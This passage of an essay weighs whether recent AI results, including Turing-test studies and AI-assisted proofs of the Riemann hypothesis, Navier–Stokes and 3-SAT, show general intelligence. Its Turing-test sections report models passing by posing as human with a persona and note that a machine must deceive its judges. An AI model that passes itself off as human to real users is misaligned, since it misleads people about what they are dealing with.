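Judges caught the machine far more often in two tougher experiments, but both used weaker models. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) set no time limit, and conversations with GPT-4-Turbo lasted about 14 minutes on average. All but one of the 37 judges identified the machine. Temtsin and colleagues also ran the game Turing started from, in which a man pretends to be a woman and a real woman helps the judge. Judges identified the man only 43% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues take Turing to mean that a machine passes if judges are no better at spotting it than at spotting the man, so the machine is compared with a human who is also pretending.

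*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) compares two versions of the test. In the simple version, people chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always an AI with a persona, and 44% recognised it as an AI. In the harder version, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and the AI side by side, had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and earned a bonus for a correct answer; 71% identified the AI. Several conditions changed at once, so we can't tell which one helped, and the harder version had only 31 judges. The model also had about one four-hundredth as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the large Llama model that Jones and Bergen tested.

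Giving judges more time may not, by itself, help them much. Temtsin and colleagues found that duration had no significant effect. In Jones and Bergen's online groups, judges picked Llama with a persona as the human in 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If judges use the extra ten minutes for more small talk, they probably won't learn much about the machine's weaknesses.

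Models can be hard to spot in group chats too. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute conversations of four participants, with both people and models acting as judges. The participants sometimes mistook models for humans.

Jones and Bergen leave tests that last an hour or more, or that use expert judges, to future work. The best-known plan for a long test comes from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a machine to pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who doesn't. Kurzweil published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). According to the excerpt in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which takes 24 hours in total. Matthew_Barnett's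 *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a Metaculus question about the bet, has shown an 85% chance that a machine will pass by 2029.

A pass under those rules would mean much more if the judges were experts who used the two hours to teach each candidate something new and then test whether it had learned it. A failure would mean less, because the machine has to deceive the judges, and a system that could do everything a person can would still lose if it said it was an AI.

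### One model or everything a company has built

The best-known Turing test score, 73%, belongs to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, so Jones and Bergen had to use GPT-5 for their longer experiment. Astra may well do better than either model, but anyone who credits it with GPT-4.5's score is assuming that a new model keeps every ability of the older ones.

Crediting Astra with September's Navier–Stokes proof would be a worse mistake, because a stronger internal model from the same company found it.

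If the candidate for AGI is everything OpenAI has built, which is a coherent choice, then the human comparison group should change too. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours in total, about as many as 440 people work in a year. The fair comparison is with a large research institute rather than a lone mathematician.

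A collection of models also needs something to decide which one handles each task. If software does this, the user is dealing with a single system, however many models it contains. If an OpenAI employee has to notice that a problem is too hard for Astra and pass it to the internal model, a human is supplying part of the general ability. Judging what a task requires and who should do it is a large part of many managers' jobs.

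A test could settle this if testers submitted a varied set of tasks to the whole collection through a single interface. Every part would have to be running at the same time, nobody at the company could choose which model handled a task, and the company would publish the cost. OpenAI could run such a test now, but outsiders can't because they have no access to the internal model. So far, they know that it can find a proof, but not whether it could also organise a trip or keep accounts.

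The same gap affects the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came from an unreleased Anthropic model, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic's public models do well on freelance projects, but those scores aren't evidence about the unreleased model. It probably shares most of their abilities, but a claim that one system can both produce the proof and complete freelance projects should rest on tests of that system.

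### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. As Aaronson (2026) describes it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the number of primes up to *n* never differs by much more than √*n* from what we would expect if each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026, after working on it with Claude.

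In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge says he had two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy" problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding part of the real one. From there, he says, Claude "began to leave me in awe" and "far outpaced me near the finish line". One step involved a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain whose length grows as the square root of the quantity under study. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish mathematicians, and he says there were tens of such moments.

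Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. If AGI had arrived, he argued, nobody would have needed a human mathematician to guide the whole process. He thought current AI could not have found the proof on its own.

Marcus and Alpöge disagree less than they seem to. Both say that Alpöge chose the direction, and Marcus doesn't deny that Claude did remarkable work after that. But the phrase "guide the whole process" fits badly with Alpöge's description of the final stage. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so his praise warrants some caution, but mathematicians don't usually gain by giving away credit for the most famous problem in their field.

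Some of the help may have come from another company's AI. Alpöge's timeline of the advances starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. In the Navier–Stokes case, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told Live Science that OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A log of everything people typed to a model could therefore leave out help that came before the project began.

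### Do human experts work without help?

Few human experts would pass a test that forbids help. Andrew Wiles spent years working almost alone on Fermat's Last Theorem, but he started because Ken Ribet had shown that proving another conjecture would also prove the theorem. He later fixed a gap in his first proof with his former student Richard Taylor. Doctoral students typically get more help. Their supervisors often suggest the problem and a promising approach, and nobody concludes that the students lack general intelligence.

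Marcus's standard is also much higher than it sounds. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so an AI that needed guidance to do it hasn't fallen short of any ordinary human. One person may have come close. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. By any criterion that compares AI with individual people, a system can be AGI and still need help at the limit of human knowledge.

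His objection is much stronger against a claim of autonomy. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", and a proof that depended on a mathematician's choice of direction can't show that Claude meets that requirement. We also expect doctoral students to learn to choose problems and approaches. If a model needs an expert to set the direction every time, it lacks an ability that experienced researchers have.

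The persona in the Turing test is a simpler case of the same weakness. Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 36% of the time without it and 73% of the time with it, and the persona was only a few lines written by people. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the pass, since every AI system needs some instructions. But Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human and yet may be less able to work out how to do so. A skilled person with the same goal would probably think of a persona without being told to.

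### A breakthrough with no human input

A result from October is evidence against the view that AI always needs this guidance. In the 3-SAT problem, a computer gets a list of conditions about yes-or-no variables and must work out whether any combination of answers satisfies them all. Each condition offers three alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Most computer scientists believed that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that the time would always grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*.

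Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this belief with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. If the exponent were √*n*, for example, 10,000 variables would require about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

| 2026 result | AI system | Human part in finding it |
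|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, September | Internal OpenAI model running as thousands of agents | Disputed |
| 3-SAT, October | Internal Claude model | None for the core algorithm |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Unreleased Claude model | An expert chose the direction |

The 3-SAT result shows that a current model can produce the decisive idea in a major discovery without expert help. Somebody presumably gave Claude the problem, but human researchers often get their problems from other people too. The result doesn't show that Claude could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, because one problem may need far more guidance than another.

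A success doesn't show how often a model can do this, because companies announce the problems their models solve and say much less about the ones they fail to solve. An algorithm found in one of ten attempts would be better evidence of reliable ability than one found in one of ten thousand.

### How far mathematics carries

None of these proofs shows that a system is general. Williams suggests that we may live in a world where AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Marcus gives a reason to expect this. Alpöge and Claude relied on two tools that have no equivalent in medicine or business: Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote in Lean over several years.

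This is a good reason not to predict a medical breakthrough from a mathematical one. It isn't evidence that the model is narrow, since human mathematicians also depend on libraries. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov, which he considers a special-purpose use of brute force. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while language models such as Claude also write software and answer questions about almost anything. A model can be general even if its best results depend on unusually favourable conditions.

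Marcus's charge of brute force looked stronger when he made it than it does now. The original proof ran to 17 million lines, or 250,000 pages, which he called "hardly elegant". Three days later a version with 76,000 lines appeared, more than 200 times shorter, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it passed his computer checks. Aaronson still expects people to need years to explain and reconstruct the ideas. Explaining a proof to colleagues is part of a mathematician's job, and passing a computer check doesn't show that the proof's author can do it.

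### Measuring the help

Researchers could test how much guidance matters by giving the same unsolved problems to a model alone, to mathematicians alone, and to mathematicians working with the model. Suppose the model alone solves three out of 20, the mathematicians alone solve one, and the pairs solve nine. Adding a mathematician to the model then yields six more solutions, and adding the model to a mathematician yields eight more. There would be no single correct way to divide the credit for the nine, but the three solved by the model alone would measure what it can do unaided.

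A fourth group should pair the model with people who know no advanced mathematics and can only encourage it or ask it to try again. If this group did nearly as well as the experts, then the model mostly lacked persistence, which a better harness might supply. If the experts did much better, Marcus would be right that their judgment still matters. The researchers would need to fix the list of problems and the computing budget in advance and publish every failure. They couldn't include the Riemann hypothesis, since future models will have been trained on the proof.
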